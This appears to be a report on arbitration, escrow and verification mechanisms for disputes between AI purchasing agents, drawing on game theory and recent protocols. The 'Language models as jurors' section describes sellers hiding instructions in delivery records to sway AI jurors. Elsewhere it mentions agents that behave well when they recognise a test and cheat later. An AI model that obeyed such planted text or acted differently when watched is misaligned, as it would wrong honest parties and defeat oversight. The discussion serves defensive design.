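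*Belief Management and Optimal Arbitration* (Balzer and Schneider, 2019) models arbitration that either side can veto. If arbitration fails, what the two sides learn from the failure can affect how they fight. The paper shows that designing the best arbitration procedure amounts to choosing what the two sides should believe about each other when a fight breaks out.

According to Balzer and Schneider, the arbitrator should aim for fights that waste little and in which an agent's true strength makes a large difference to the result. The second aim matters because the prospect of a fight that would go very badly for it stops a weak agent from pretending to be strong. If that prospect deters weak agents enough, the arbitrator needs to allow fewer fights.

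This approach suggests a problem for the escrow custodian if two purchasing agents discover they are equally strong, because they may then settle into the symmetric war of attrition, which on average uses up the whole escrow. The custodian might do better to say only that arbitration has failed, not why. Even that reveals something if both agents know the rule, as they do in the example. Agents also have a reason to tell the arbitrator things that will mislead their rival later.

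Balzer and Schneider assume that failed arbitration leaves an agent no worse off than refusing arbitration would. That may not hold if arbitration takes time or exposes an agent's evidence. They mention penalties for refusing as one way to make the assumption hold. The escrow custodian could charge the side that refuses for the hours that follow, though the charge would also penalize agents with good reason to distrust the arbitrator.

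### A computer as mediator

Casella and colleagues tested the theory on 144 people, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College. Pairs played the game described above with a prize of 100. In some rounds they sent messages directly to each other before making demands. In others they reported privately to a computer that followed the optimal mediation rule. The experimenters displayed this rule on a screen throughout. Players could lie or stay silent in both cases.

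| | Direct messages | Computer mediator | Theory for the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak players who admitted it, half of players strong | 31% | 57% | 100% |
| Disputes settled peacefully, half strong | 57% | 55% | 87.5% |
| Weak players who admitted it, a third strong | 30% | 64% | 100% |
| Disputes settled peacefully, a third strong | 49% | 46% | 78% |

The mediator made weak players much more honest, as the theory predicts, but it didn't produce more peace. The small differences in peace between the two treatments could easily be due to chance.

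When half the players were strong, one cause was that many weak players still lied, so the computer withdrew more often than it should have. The other was that strong players who had reported honestly rejected more than a third of the 50–50 offers they received. They had some reason to, because the optimal rule makes a strong player indifferent between accepting 50 and fighting only if everyone is honest. If one weak player in ten claims to be strong, fighting is worth about 50.3, so a player who cares only about money should reject the offer.

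Casella and colleagues prove that even the slightest dishonesty has this effect in the range where the mediator needs to hide information. Even if everyone is honest, there is a second equilibrium in which strong players always reject 50. A strong player's acceptance matters only if the rival also accepts, and if other strong players refuse, any rival who accepts is weak. The mediator would then prevent only about 56 per cent of fights.

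A custodian could make the rule safer by accepting a slightly lower predicted rate of peace. Suppose the mediator recommends 50–50 to a quarter of the mixed pairs instead of three-eighths, and to 40 per cent of the strong pairs instead of half. Weak agents still have no reason to lie, and the predicted rate of peace falls only from 87.5 to 85 per cent. But a strong agent now does better to accept 50 as long as other strong agents do and no more than a third of weak agents claim to be strong. If the mediator always reveals the rival's report, the predicted rate is 80 per cent, and the rule still works when up to three-quarters of weak agents lie. These figures are calculated from the same game, but Casella and colleagues did not test either rule.

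Extra margin would not solve everything. When a third of the players were strong, the optimal rule hid nothing, and peace was still much less common than predicted. Many strong players there claimed to be weak or stayed silent, then rejected what the computer recommended. They lost almost nothing by doing this, because a strong player who met a weak one got 70 either way, but it turned settlements into fights. A rule that relies on nearly indifferent agents to choose peace is likely to have this problem, so the custodian should make the payoff from peace noticeably higher than the payoff from fighting.

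The experiment's human mediators, who were other players with no training and no fixed rule, did worst. Their disputes ended in peace 50 per cent of the time when half the players were strong and 40 per cent when a third were. AI agents may calculate their best reply more reliably than students do. That would help only if each agent also expected its rivals to be honest, because the best reply to a suspected liar is to fight.

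### Preparing for the fight

The results so far take the number of strong agents as given. But agents can make themselves stronger before a dispute starts, for example by collecting evidence or setting aside a budget for lawsuits. If a new procedure makes fights less likely, preparing for one is less risky, so more agents may prepare.

*Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2017) adds a first step to the model, in which each side secretly decides whether to pay to become strong, which the paper calls arming. The two sides then make demands, and they fight if the demands add up to more than the prize. The paper examines how arming changes if the two sides can talk first or use a mediator.

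Suppose the payoffs are the same as before and arming reduces an agent's payoff by 12.5. Without talks, half of the agents arm in equilibrium, and fights occur only when both agents are armed, which is a quarter of all pairs. At this point, the benefit of arming exactly offsets the 12.5. An armed agent does better against unarmed rivals, but it has a 50 per cent chance of ending up in a fight.

Now suppose that direct talks enable one strong pair in ten to settle. Arming becomes safer, so more agents do it, until about 56 per cent are armed and an armed agent again has a 50 per cent chance of having to fight. Because strong pairs are now more common, the share of disputes that end in a fight rises from 25 to 28 per cent. The talks would have reduced fighting if the number of armed agents had stayed the same.

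A mediator doesn't have this effect. It prevents fights without giving strong agents more than they would expect from fighting, so the gains go to weak agents, which makes staying weak more attractive. With the same costs, the share of agents that arm falls to about 44 per cent, and only 16 per cent of disputes end in a fight.

| | Agents that arm | Disputes that end in a fight | Value left for the pair, after arming costs |
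|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | 50% | 25% | 80 |
| Direct talks that settle one strong pair in ten | 56% | 28% | 78 |
| Optimal mediator | 44% | 16% | 84 |

Meirowitz and colleagues prove that no procedure without outside money or inside information would do better than the mediator, even one designed to discourage arming. An arbitrator that gives each type the same expected payoff as the mediator should have the same effect on arming.

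The results on talks and mediation apply when the cost of arming is moderate, between about 11.4 and 14 in this example. They also assume that arming is secret. If A could see that B had armed, A might back down and avoid a fight. Casella and colleagues point out that the mediator in the model follows the kind of rule that worked poorly in the laboratory.

The mediator must also be able to withdraw and let a strong pair fight. Meirowitz and colleagues find that mediation keeps its advantages as long as the two sides don't reach a deal too often after the mediator withdraws. This could be a problem with AI agents, which can resume bargaining within seconds. If strong agents expect to reach a deal as soon as the mediator leaves, its departure no longer deters anyone from claiming to be strong. The custodian may have to stop the agents from negotiating for a while after mediation fails, which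 goes against the usual advice to keep them talking.

A custodian can avoid much of this difficulty by getting both agents to accept binding arbitration before either has armed. Suppose the arbitrator always divides the escrow equally and neither side can refuse. Each agent then gets 50, compared with an average of 40 without talks, and arming is a waste of money. Agents that don't yet know whether they will be strong should accept. An agent that already has a large legal budget may not, so a platform would have to make arbitration a condition of trading there.

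An arbitrator that always splits the disputed amount equally would attract false claims, as an automatic split does, so in practice it has to look at the merits. This again gives agents a reason to prepare, but they now prepare by finding evidence that helps the arbitrator decide. Having a budget to outlast the other side no longer helps them.

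## What arbitration systems exist for AI agents, and how do they treat delay?

By October 2026, several organisations had launched or drafted arbitration systems for AI agents. Their documents mostly explain how to record terms, file a dispute and reach a ruling. Few of the systems charge parties for delay. There is very little evidence that agents have used them.

### Launches and drafts

The American Arbitration Association, a large private provider of arbitration, and the software company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol on 24 June 2026. It is an open standard for recording the terms of a deal between agents. Before paying, an agent downloads the terms and checks them against a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. The fingerprint goes into the payment record. According to the association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*,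 this proves what the two sides agreed but doesn't make the agreement enforceable.

The protocol would settle an argument between A and B about which refund terms applied, but not about whether the goods arrived. It also does little about delay. The Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, a draft from before the launch, requires only the web address of the terms and makes naming an arbitrator optional. The protocol's advisory section on disputes, *Level 4*, has fields for the arbitrator's rules, jurisdiction and contact address, but none for fees or deadlines, which depend on the arbitrator the parties choose.

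On 10 July, 27 companies led by the GenLayer Foundation launched Internet Court, a standard that combines payment, escrow and dispute resolution (The Sociable, *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes*, 2026). A version was already running on a test network in March. According to Heurist's *internetcourt* (2026), a listing in a software directory, the contract settles at once if both parties agree on the outcome. If they don't, they submit evidence and a jury of AI models rules for one side or declares the case undetermined.

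Immediate settlement by agreement is a good feature because it lets the parties stop at any time. The "undetermined" ruling is riskier because, if the money stays locked afterward, an agent that benefits from the status quo can preserve it just by confusing the jury.

The jury runs on GenLayer, a blockchain network whose validators (the computers that check transactions) use AI models. One validator proposes a result and the others vote on it. According to GenLayer, anyone can then appeal to a larger group within a set period. DAIC Capital, an investment firm, wrote in 2025 that an appeal would require a bond in GenLayer's token.

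As of October 2026, Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, had a plan for handling disputes on its Arc blockchain but had not described it as live. There are also two Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire within six months. *ADP* (2025) defines formats for evidence and awards but leaves fees and procedure to whoever runs the case. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026) starts from the premise that a valid cryptographic proof of a transaction doesn't show that the transaction satisfied the contract.

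None of this is evidence that people use these systems. Google, IBM and Circle were among the founding contributors to the Legal Context Protocol, but contributing to a standard doesn't mean sending disputes through it. The March listing for Internet Court showed four installations. Kleros, an older system on the Ethereum blockchain, has the best record, with more than 1,000 disputes settled since 2019.

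### A challenge backed by a bond

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a dispute procedure for agents that hire other agents. The paper gives no figures, so the amounts here are only an example. Agent A hires agent B for 100 and puts the money in escrow. B adds a stake of 40 before starting work. After B delivers, the contract will pay B unless A objects within a set period. To object, A must post a bond that matches B's stake. If software can't settle the dispute, for instance by running agreed tests, a panel of human experts or AI agents rules on it, and the contract releases or confiscates the money accordingly.

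The challenge period protects well against delay, because the deal closes automatically if A does nothing. The bond also discourages weak objections. If A forfeits its bond when it loses, a baseless objection earns A 100 if the panel rules wrongly and costs A 40 if it rules correctly, so objecting is profitable only if the panel errs more than 40/140 of the time, or about 29 per cent.

Once A has objected, though, the bond does nothing to speed up the case, because it is the same size after an hour as after a month. B is waiting for 140, which is its fee plus its stake. If A knows its objection is baseless, it has tied up only an extra 40. If both agents lose money at the same rate on idle funds, each day of delay costs B 3.5 times as much as it costs A, so A can offer to drop the case in return for a discount.

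Tomašev and colleagues set no deadline for the panel and don't say who pays it or whether the loser can appeal. A custodian that used their design would have to add those rules. Charging the eventual loser for each day of the dispute would make a baseless objection more expensive the longer it lasts.

### Staked jurors and repeated appeals

*Accord* (Schuh, 2026) describes a system for the Solana blockchain in which jurors deposit money that they lose if they vote against the final ruling. In the paper's example, a client and a developer dispute 2,000 USDC in escrow. The side that files pays 20 USDC, of which 15 is for three jurors and 5 goes towards a reward for a successful appeal.

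Software draws the jurors at random from people who have each deposited at least 1,000 units of collateral, and those with larger deposits are more likely to be selected. The jurors review the evidence and submit sealed votes, then reveal them. Anyone who disagrees with the result has 72 hours to appeal. If nobody does, the ruling is final after about four days. If two of the three jurors voted with the ruling, each of them earns 7 USDC plus half of the 200 units that the third juror loses.

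Each appeal goes to a new panel with one more than twice as many members as the previous one, and a case can have at most three appeals. The costs below follow from Schuh's formulas.

| Appeal | Jurors | Paid in advance | Of which bond | Cost if the appeal fails and the bond is returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 75 | 35 | 40 |
| Second | 15 | 155 | 75 | 80 |
| Third | 31 | 315 | 155 | 160 |

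Schuh writes that the bond comes back when the dispute ends. He also mentions forfeited bonds but doesn't explain when an appellant forfeits one. If an appellant forfeits its bond when an appeal fails, delay costs nearly twice as much as the last column shows.

A party can therefore appeal repeatedly, up to a limit. Three failed appeals cost 280, and if later rounds take as long as the first, the whole sequence lasts about two weeks. This works like a daily charge for delay that doubles with each appeal. The first appeal adds about four days at 10 a day, and the second adds another four at 20 a day.

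These prices may be too low to stop an outside beneficiary. Accord lets anyone appeal, including someone with no claim on the escrow. A competitor that earns 3 per hour from the deadlock, as in the earlier example, could pay 120 for the first two appeals and earn about 576 during the extra eight days. It wouldn't need to bribe A or B. Limiting appeals to the named parties would at least force it to get one of them to cooperate.

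Parties can also introduce new evidence at each appeal. A party might keep its best document for a later round, which would make the first ruling worth little to either side. The custodian could refuse late evidence if the party already had it when the case began.

The jurors collect the charge. They share 15 in fees if the case stops at the first ruling and 280 if it goes through all three appeals, so the pool as a whole gains from long disputes. An individual juror has less reason to provoke an appeal with a bad vote, because the juror loses 200 if a later panel overturns it.

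Jurors can also block a ruling by staying silent. If fewer than two-thirds of a panel reveal their votes, Accord draws a new one, and after three failed draws it closes the case without a ruling and returns the fees. Each silent juror loses 200 per draw. Schuh stresses that silence can't produce a wrong ruling, but an agent that benefits from the status quo may want no ruling at all. The escrow program needs its own rule for what happens to the 2,000 when a case closes this way.

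### The price of capturing a ruling

To bribe a juror, an attacker has to cover at least the lost fee of 5 and the penalty of 200. If a unit of collateral is worth 1 USDC, bribing two of the first three jurors costs at least 410 USDC, much less than the 2,000 prize. The attacker has to bribe another majority each time the victim appeals.

| Appeals by the victim | Jurors to bribe in total | Minimum cost |
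|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 410 |
| One | 6 | 1,230 |
| Two | 14 | 2,870 |
| Three | 30 | 6,150 |

The bribes cost more than the escrow is worth only if the victim is prepared to appeal twice, which means paying 230 in advance. An agent that has spent its budget may therefore lose to a bribe that a richer agent could have defeated by appealing.

The penalty in this example is also unusually large. Schuh suggests 2 to 10 times the fee as a common range, which would be 10 to 50 here. At 50, bribing all 30 jurors would cost only 1,650, so bribing every panel would be profitable. A pool with those settings shouldn't handle a 2,000 dispute.

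Even these prices assume that the attacker pays its bribes. It can instead promise to compensate jurors only if the side they were bribed to support loses. If enough jurors believe the promise, that side wins and the attacker pays nothing. Schuh answers that further appeals make the promise more expensive to back, and that a captured pool's collateral would lose its value.

An attacker can also pay the victim not to appeal. Suppose an appeal costs 40 and the victim thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning back the 2,000. Appealing is then worth about 1,160 to the victim. If the attacker pays the victim that amount, its total spending, including the first two bribes, is about 1,570. A victim who trusts the next panel less would accept a smaller payment.

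An attacker can also buy collateral to fill more seats on a panel. With 40 per cent of a pool's deposits, the attacker would win a majority on about 35 per cent of three-juror panels, but on only 13 per cent of 31-juror panels. With 60 per cent of the deposits, the attacker's chance would rise from 65 per cent on a three-juror panel to 87 per cent on a 31-juror panel. Splitting the deposits among several accounts doesn't increase the chance of filling the first seat, but it lets one owner fill several seats on the same panel. Accord can require jurors to hold a credential, such as proof of being a unique person, which makes extra identities more expensive.

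Schuh also reports that in March 2025, someone with about 25 per cent of the votes in UMA changed the outcome of a disputed $7 million market on the betting site Polymarket. In UMA, token holders vote directly instead of drawing a jury.

### What happens when time runs out

An escrow can have a deadline without an arbitrator. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) describes a payment system in which an operator pays the seller from escrow when it receives evidence of delivery. If the operator hasn't paid by the escrow's expiry date, the buyer can take the money back without anyone's permission. The buyer also has a limited period to challenge a payment, with an optional arbitrator.

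The expiry date prevents an endless deadlock, but it gives the buyer a reason to want delay, because if the goods have arrived and the operator is slow to act, the buyer may end up with both the goods and the money. Mohammadkhani and colleagues leave a safety margin before the expiry date, but they accept that an operator might deliberately delay a payment. A buyer that could pay the operator to do so would gain. Their design is a vendor's draft, and they had not yet measured a working escrow.

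Agent Legal Context's *Dispute Resolution*, an early draft related to the Legal Context Protocol, has the opposite problem. A case moves from evidence to a hearing and a ruling, followed by at most one appeal and a final ruling, but no stage has a time limit. The draft does allow fixed rules to settle small disputes automatically, such as those under $1,000.

| System | Who pays while the case is open | Appeals | Final date |
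|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Context Protocol | Depends on the chosen arbitrator | Depends on the chosen arbitrator | Depends on the chosen arbitrator |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Both sides have money tied up | No rule given | For raising a challenge, but not for the ruling |
| Schuh | The filer, then whoever appeals | Up to three | After about two weeks, possibly without a ruling |
| Mohammadkhani and colleagues | The buyer's money stays in escrow | Optional arbitrator | When the escrow or the refund period expires |

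### Language models as jurors

AI jurors could shorten every stage of these procedures, since a model can read a case file in seconds. But AI jurors also make it easier for a party to manipulate the result. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent may hide instructions in its work to trick the AI models that check it. A seller could similarly hide an instruction in a delivery record for any model reading it to rule in the seller's favor. Accord's fingerprint check wouldn't help, because it only shows that every juror received the same file, including the hidden instruction.

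Larger panels don't solve this if the jurors share weaknesses. Schuh calculates that when each juror is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a panel of three is right 97 per cent of the time. But if half of each juror's errors come from a flaw in a model that they all use, every juror is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, so a panel of any size can be right at most 95 per cent of the time. An honest party that appeals in one of those cases pays for seven jurors, then fifteen, and loses each time.

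Rewarding jurors for agreeing with each other makes the problem worse. A juror that uses a different model and spots the hidden instruction would lose 200 for voting against the rest, so it does better to vote the way it expects the common model to vote.

Tomašev and colleagues list dependence on a few underlying models as a threat, but they don't measure how often it would corrupt a ruling. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) name law as one of the fields where agents struggle most, because only a qualified person can check the answer. They also note that small changes in wording can alter a model's output. A losing party might therefore appeal with the same evidence phrased differently.

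A custodian could reduce these risks by choosing jurors that run different models and having people decide the last appeal. The early Agent Legal Context draft similarly requires that any dispute above the limit for automatic settlement be able to reach a process run by humans. Human review makes the last round slower, so it should cost enough that a party wouldn't request it just to gain time.

### When the agent has nothing to lose

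Accord issues rulings and leaves enforcement to the program that holds the escrow. That program can hand over the 2,000, but it can't collect anything the losing agent didn't deposit. If B's delay has cost A another 500 in lost orders, a ruling for A won't recover it. Tomašev and colleagues let errors discovered after the challenge period count against an agent's reputation, but this does little to deter an agent that can start again under a new identity.

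To collect more than the deposit, A has to pursue B's principal, the person or firm B acts for. Courts in more than 170 countries can enforce an award made under the American Arbitration Association's rules, thanks to a treaty called the New York Convention, according to the Legal Context Protocol. But A has to show who the principal is and that it agreed to arbitration. At the protocol's lowest level, going ahead with a purchase counts as consent, without a signature. A higher level adds a digital signature that ties a specific party to the terms. A custodian that wants to be able to pursue B's principal should require that signature before the deal.

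It is less clear whether the owner is responsible for everything its agent does. The American Arbitration Association says US law already allows contracts made by electronic agents, even if no person reviewed the terms. But in a 2026 paper described in Forkast's *AAA Warns Existing Law Cannot Handle Agent Commerce*, the association's president, Bridget McCormack, and the law professor David Hoffman argue that existing contract and agency law is poorly equipped for autonomous agents. Even if a contract is valid, the parties may still disagree about whether the agent had authority to make it, which can cause further delay.

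Courts are also too expensive for small claims. No owner will hire a lawyer in another country to recover 100. The protocol's guidance recommends checking delivery before payment when there are many small transactions, because resolving disputes afterwards would cost too much. For these transactions, the threat of losing a deposit large enough to cover the harm from delay is more credible than the threat of a lawsuit.

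Subcontracting makes liability harder to trace. If A hires B and B hires C, Tomašev and colleagues would let A claim from B, which would then claim from C. They also propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything further down or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. This gives A one party to pursue, provided that party or its owner can pay.

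In such a chain, B's challenge period should end some time after A's. Suppose instead that each buyer has three days to object. C delivers on Monday, B passes the work on to A on Tuesday, and A objects on Friday. B's time to object to C's work ran out on Thursday, so B bears the whole loss even if C caused it. The custodian could also hear A's claim against B and B's claim against C as one case, so that B and C don't start a second dispute when the first one ends.

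## What can a trusted verifier settle, and who checks the verifier?

The arbitration systems above decide who gets the money. A verifier only establishes facts, such as whether the goods arrived, and leaves the terms to the disputants. Its reports can remove some of the reasons for prolonging a dispute if both sides have grounds to believe them.

### What verification can and cannot settle

| What the verifier establishes | Escrow example | Obstacle it removes |
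|---|---|---|
| Past conduct | The carrier delivered the goods on Monday | Disagreement about facts, or about who kept a promise |
| Present strength or costs | B's evidence would win in court | Private information |
| Future commitments | A cannot reopen a settled claim | Fear that the other side will break the deal |

Verification doesn't help agents that agree on the facts but disagree about what is fair. A verifier can confirm that A paid in 70 of the 100, but it can't settle whether refunds should match contributions, as A wanted in the earlier example, or be equal, as B wanted. Verification also doesn't change what A or an outsider earns while the dispute is open.

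In the arbitration example, where a fight reduces the prize from 100 to 70, proof of each agent's strength can prevent every fight. Equally matched agents accept a 50–50 split, and a strong agent facing a weak one accepts 70–30. Without that proof, the best mediator has to rely on what the agents report and prevents only 87.5 per cent of fights.

But letting agents prove their strength also rewards them for becoming strong. Suppose, as before, that becoming strong costs 12.5. With these splits, a strong agent gets 20 more than a weak one against either kind of rival, so every agent pays to become strong. Nobody fights, but each pair is left with 75, compared with 84 under the optimal mediator and 80 with no talks. (These figures are calculated from the same game and are not published results.) It therefore seems wise for a custodian to verify facts about who is owed the money, but not legal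 budgets.

### Why an agent may refuse to prove its strength

If everyone knows that B can prove its strength, a strong B will normally do so, because proof gets it a better offer from A. A then treats silence as a sign of weakness, so a B of middling strength has a reason to disclose too. Economists call this unravelling. It can fail if proof is expensive, or if A isn't sure that B is able to prove anything.

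*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) analyses another reason for staying silent: the proof may expose a weakness. For example, two countries dispute a territory. Country 2 privately knows whether its army is strong and has a weak point that Country 1 can't locate. Inspectors who assess the army will also find the weak point.

Suppose the territory is worth 100 and a war reduces each side's payoff by 10. Country 2 would win with a probability of 60 per cent if it is strong and 30 per cent if it is weak, so its expected payoff from fighting is either 50 or 20. If Country 1 thinks a strong army is less than 60 per cent likely, its best offer is 20, which only a weak Country 2 accepts. A strong Country 2 could let the inspectors in and get an offer of 50. But Country 1 would then know where to strike, and if the strike lowered Country 2's payoff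 by 15, Country 2 would end up with 35. It does better to keep the inspectors out and fight, for an expected payoff of 50.

Conditional disclosure solves this problem. Country 2 opens its gates only if Country 1 has already bound itself to offer a strong rival, for example, 60 and to leave the weak point alone. Both then do better than in a war, where Country 1 would get 30 and Country 2 would get 50. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove more generally that agents with such devices can reach, in equilibrium, any feasible outcome that gives each agent at least what it could secure if the others jointly punished it while keeping their private information from it.

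The device in the proof discloses everything or nothing, and only to parties that are bound. If Country 2 could show its army without showing the weak point, it wouldn't need the condition, because ordinary unravelling would be enough. A custodian should therefore first try to separate the facts necessary for the bargain from the rest, for example by letting B prove what a contract says without revealing its owner's price list. Conditional disclosure is for secrets that can't be separated from those facts, as when an agent can prove its future behaviour only by showing its full source code.

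Two programs that each wait for the other to disclose could wait forever. The later version of *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) avoids this with programs that simulate each other and, with a small probability ε, cooperate without checking any further. A shared random signal makes all the programs do this at the same point, so the chain of simulations ends. An agent can still gain a little by cheating. By the paper's formula, if the most any agent can earn is 100 and ε is 1 per cent, that gain is at most about 2.

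### The tools for checking

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both agents in a "secure box", where they read each other's code and report only the agreed results. If a copy tries to send out something the other agent has withheld, the box deletes its contents. They wrote that neither AI systems nor human institutions had the necessary transparency and ability to commit at the time.

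Parts of such a box exist. Secure hardware runs a program in a sealed area of a chip that the computer's owner can't read, then signs a statement of what it ran. A zero-knowledge proof is a calculation that shows a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. B could use one to prove that its account holds more than 500 without showing the balance. A neutral AI model could also read both sides' confidential files and answer one agreed question about them.

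Most of the work on these tools concerns treaties between states about AI development, not commercial disputes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists several cryptographic methods for auditing AI systems confidentially and an experimentally tested protocol for checking records of how a neural network was trained. It describes sealed hardware as potentially very useful for checking compliance with treaties.

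Chips designed for verification were still only proposed in 2025. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips that could certify how much computing power and data went into a model and how it scored on safety tests. A data centre that routinely kept such records could later use them to show what happened in a particular incident. An escrow custodian would want to use an agent's logs in the same way.

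Inspection by a neutral model was further off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says the approach is under-explored and depends on favourable progress in AI capabilities and safety. It also warns that checking every running copy of a model is difficult because inspectors have to know about all of them. A could show the verifier one copy and send another to the dispute.

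A proof is also only as reliable as the data it starts from. B can prove that a delivery record has the carrier's signature, but not that the box held the right goods. Proof that B's account holds 500 today doesn't stop its owner from adding another 500 tomorrow.

Reading an agent's intentions is harder still. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how AI systems might make binding promises, doubts that even a much more capable system could read them reliably. The essay notes that researchers have mapped the 302 neurons of a small worm but still understand little of how they work together. One reader replied that the map shows which neurons connect but not how strongly, while a neural network's files contain both. Another suggested running a copy of the agent in staged situations to see whether it betrays its partner. An agent that recognised the test could behave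 well and cheat later, which is why DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs can't tell how deep in a simulation they are.

If a custodian holds the money in escrow and the settlement contract pays out automatically, B often doesn't need to know what A intends. A's intentions then matter only for promises about conduct elsewhere, such as not filing complaints on another platform.

### Commitments made before anyone can check them

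Even perfect verification may come too late. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni 2026, Center on Long-Term Risk) divides a negotiation between two AI agents at a time T, the first moment when each knows which program the other has committed to. After T, the programs state their demands and what they'll do if talks fail. The agents split the resource if their demands are compatible. Otherwise, each carries out its fallback, which may be to fight.

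The agents make the important choices before T. Each can commit to part of a program, such as never accepting less than 50 per cent. It can open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments. It can also wait and prepare. For example, Alice might choose a program that demands everything if she can prove that Bob's program would give in, and otherwise insists on at least 50 per cent. If Bob has meanwhile committed to 70 per cent, their demands add up to 120 per cent and the two end up in conflict.

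This happens even though the model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and neither agent has private information. At T, a verifier can only confirm that the demands are incompatible. Closing a channel may make matters worse. Alice might stop listening so that Bob gains nothing by committing early to a high demand, but Bob may have stopped listening for the same reason. The model is a theoretical sketch that leaves out reputation and the choices of the agents' developers.

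This suggests that the escrow custodian should offer verification when the order is placed, before either agent has a reason to take a firm position. The custodian could also require every registered commitment to include a clause for renegotiating if the demands prove incompatible. One of DiGiovanni's examples is software that keeps such a clause separate from an agent's original demands.

The custodian should also avoid certifying threats, such as a vow to stay for 150 hours. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that threats are harder to make credible than promises when the target must make an effort to check them, because the target can decline. If a verifier certifies a commitment only when both sides ask for it, the target can still decline.

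Mutual consent doesn't make disclosure neutral, though, because a player can choose which truth to commit to based on what it gains. In *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), player A moves first and judges each move by its worst possible outcome. Without disclosure, A goes right and B gets 2. If B truthfully commits to how it would respond to a move to the left, A goes left and B gets 3.

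### Bias, bribes and hourly fees

A verifier that one side built or chose may favour that side. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that agents of similar ability build the verifier together, so that none of them can secretly bias it. The main problem it raises is the cost, which might exceed what the agents gain from being able to trust each other. An escrow of 100 is too small to justify that cost, but a platform with a million disputes might justify it.

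A bribe is worthwhile when the gain from a false report exceeds the verifier's expected loss from lying. Suppose a false report would move the whole 100 from B to A. The verifier has deposited 200, and an audit catches a false report 30 per cent of the time, so lying costs it 60 on average. A can offer 70 and still come out 30 ahead. To make the bribe unprofitable, the deposit must exceed 100/0.3, or about 333. If a false report of "undetermined" restarted an average deadlock, worth 150 to the outside competitor, the deposit would have to exceed 500.

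With three verifiers and a majority rule, A has to bribe two of them. At 60 each, that costs 120, which is more than the prize even with the original deposit of 200. But this protection disappears if one owner runs two of the three, and it weakens if they all rely on the same model, as with AI jurors.

A verifier that charges by the hour profits from delay, as does a custodian that keeps the delay charges. A flat fee removes that motive, but the verifier then earns the same for a careless report as for a careful one.

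### When cheating is rare, nobody checks

Rewarding verifiers only for the cheating they expose leads to the verifier's dilemma. If nobody cheats, checking earns nothing, so verifiers stop checking and cheating becomes profitable. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) models this for blockchain systems that accept a result unless somebody challenges it.

Landis's example can be scaled to a delivery dispute in which a seller deposits 24 and reports that the goods have arrived. If the report is false and nobody catches it, the seller earns 576. A verifier spends 1 to check the report. If the verifier exposes a false report, it gets half of the deposit, 12, and the custodian destroys the other half.

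In equilibrium under these payoffs, sellers lie in one case in 12 and verifiers skip one check in 25. At those rates, a check earns 12/12 = 1 on average, which is what it costs. For the seller, the average gain from a lie, 576/25, equals the average loss, 24 × 24/25. So some cheating always remains, and one lie in 25 succeeds.

A larger reward for detection reduces lying. If the verifier gets 24 instead of 12, sellers lie in one case in 24. A larger penalty with the same reward doesn't change how often sellers lie, because verifiers respond by checking less. But a seller that expects exposure can report itself through a second account and recover the reward, so the custodian shouldn't pay out the whole deposit.

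The custodian could instead check reports at random. Landis shows that this deters cheating if the chance of a check exceeds z/(z + s), where z is the gain from cheating and s is the deposit. In the example, that threshold is 576/600, or 96 per cent, so the custodian would still have to check almost every report. To check only one report in ten, the custodian would need a deposit of 5,184.

Landis also considers planting deliberate mistakes for verifiers to find. Somebody has to pay for the deposits lost this way, and verifiers may work out who plants the mistakes and check only that party's reports. A neater idea is to hide rewards that only a proper check can uncover. If checking costs 1 and one report in 20 hides a reward of 20, the average reward covers the cost of checking even when every seller is honest. The custodian has to fund the rewards and hide them well.

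Lee (2025), in *Looking for Attention*, proposes random attention tests. (This Lee is a computer security researcher, not the author of the divorce studies.) Whenever somebody posts a result, the system may pick one verifier and ask for two numbers that only a person who has done the underlying calculation should know. A verifier that doesn't answer in time pays a penalty. Staying attentive is worthwhile if

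cost of checking per period ≤ chance of a test in that period × penalty.

The penalty has to be at least as large as what a lazy verifier saves between tests. Lee assumes that checking costs $600 a month, so with a penalty of $498, each verifier must be tested about every 25 days. (Lee gives 75 days, but that figure fits a cost of $200 a month.) Verifiers still have an incentive to check even if a cheater can prevent a test from coinciding with its own fraud, because they still face tests when everyone else is honest.

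These results are theoretical, and passing a test proves less than it seems to. Lee notes that a verifier may do the calculations correctly and still be unable to file a valid challenge. He cites a system called Kroma, where faulty settings caused this problem in 2024. One owner with ten verifier accounts can also do the calculation once and pass all ten tests. To run such tests for deliveries, the custodian would need cases whose answers it already knows.

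Adding verifiers doesn't solve the problem by itself. In Lee's model, everyone who detects a fraud shares the reward, so with ten attentive verifiers each expects a tenth of it. Keeping twice as many verifiers attentive also requires twice as many tests.

### Can the operator cheat without anyone noticing?

So far we have assumed that the custodian follows its own rules. In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) ask when it would want to follow them. They study an auctioneer who talks to each bidder privately and can break the rules as long as no single bidder can tell. They call a deviation "safe" if everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation.

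In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If somebody bids $100 and the auctioneer charges $99, the bidder can't tell whether someone else bid $99 or the auctioneer made it up. Similarly, a middleman on a 10 per cent commission can quote the buyer a higher price than the seller asked for and keep the difference. Akbarpour and Li call a mechanism credible if the operator does at least as well by following the rules as by any safe deviation, meaning one that no single participant could detect.

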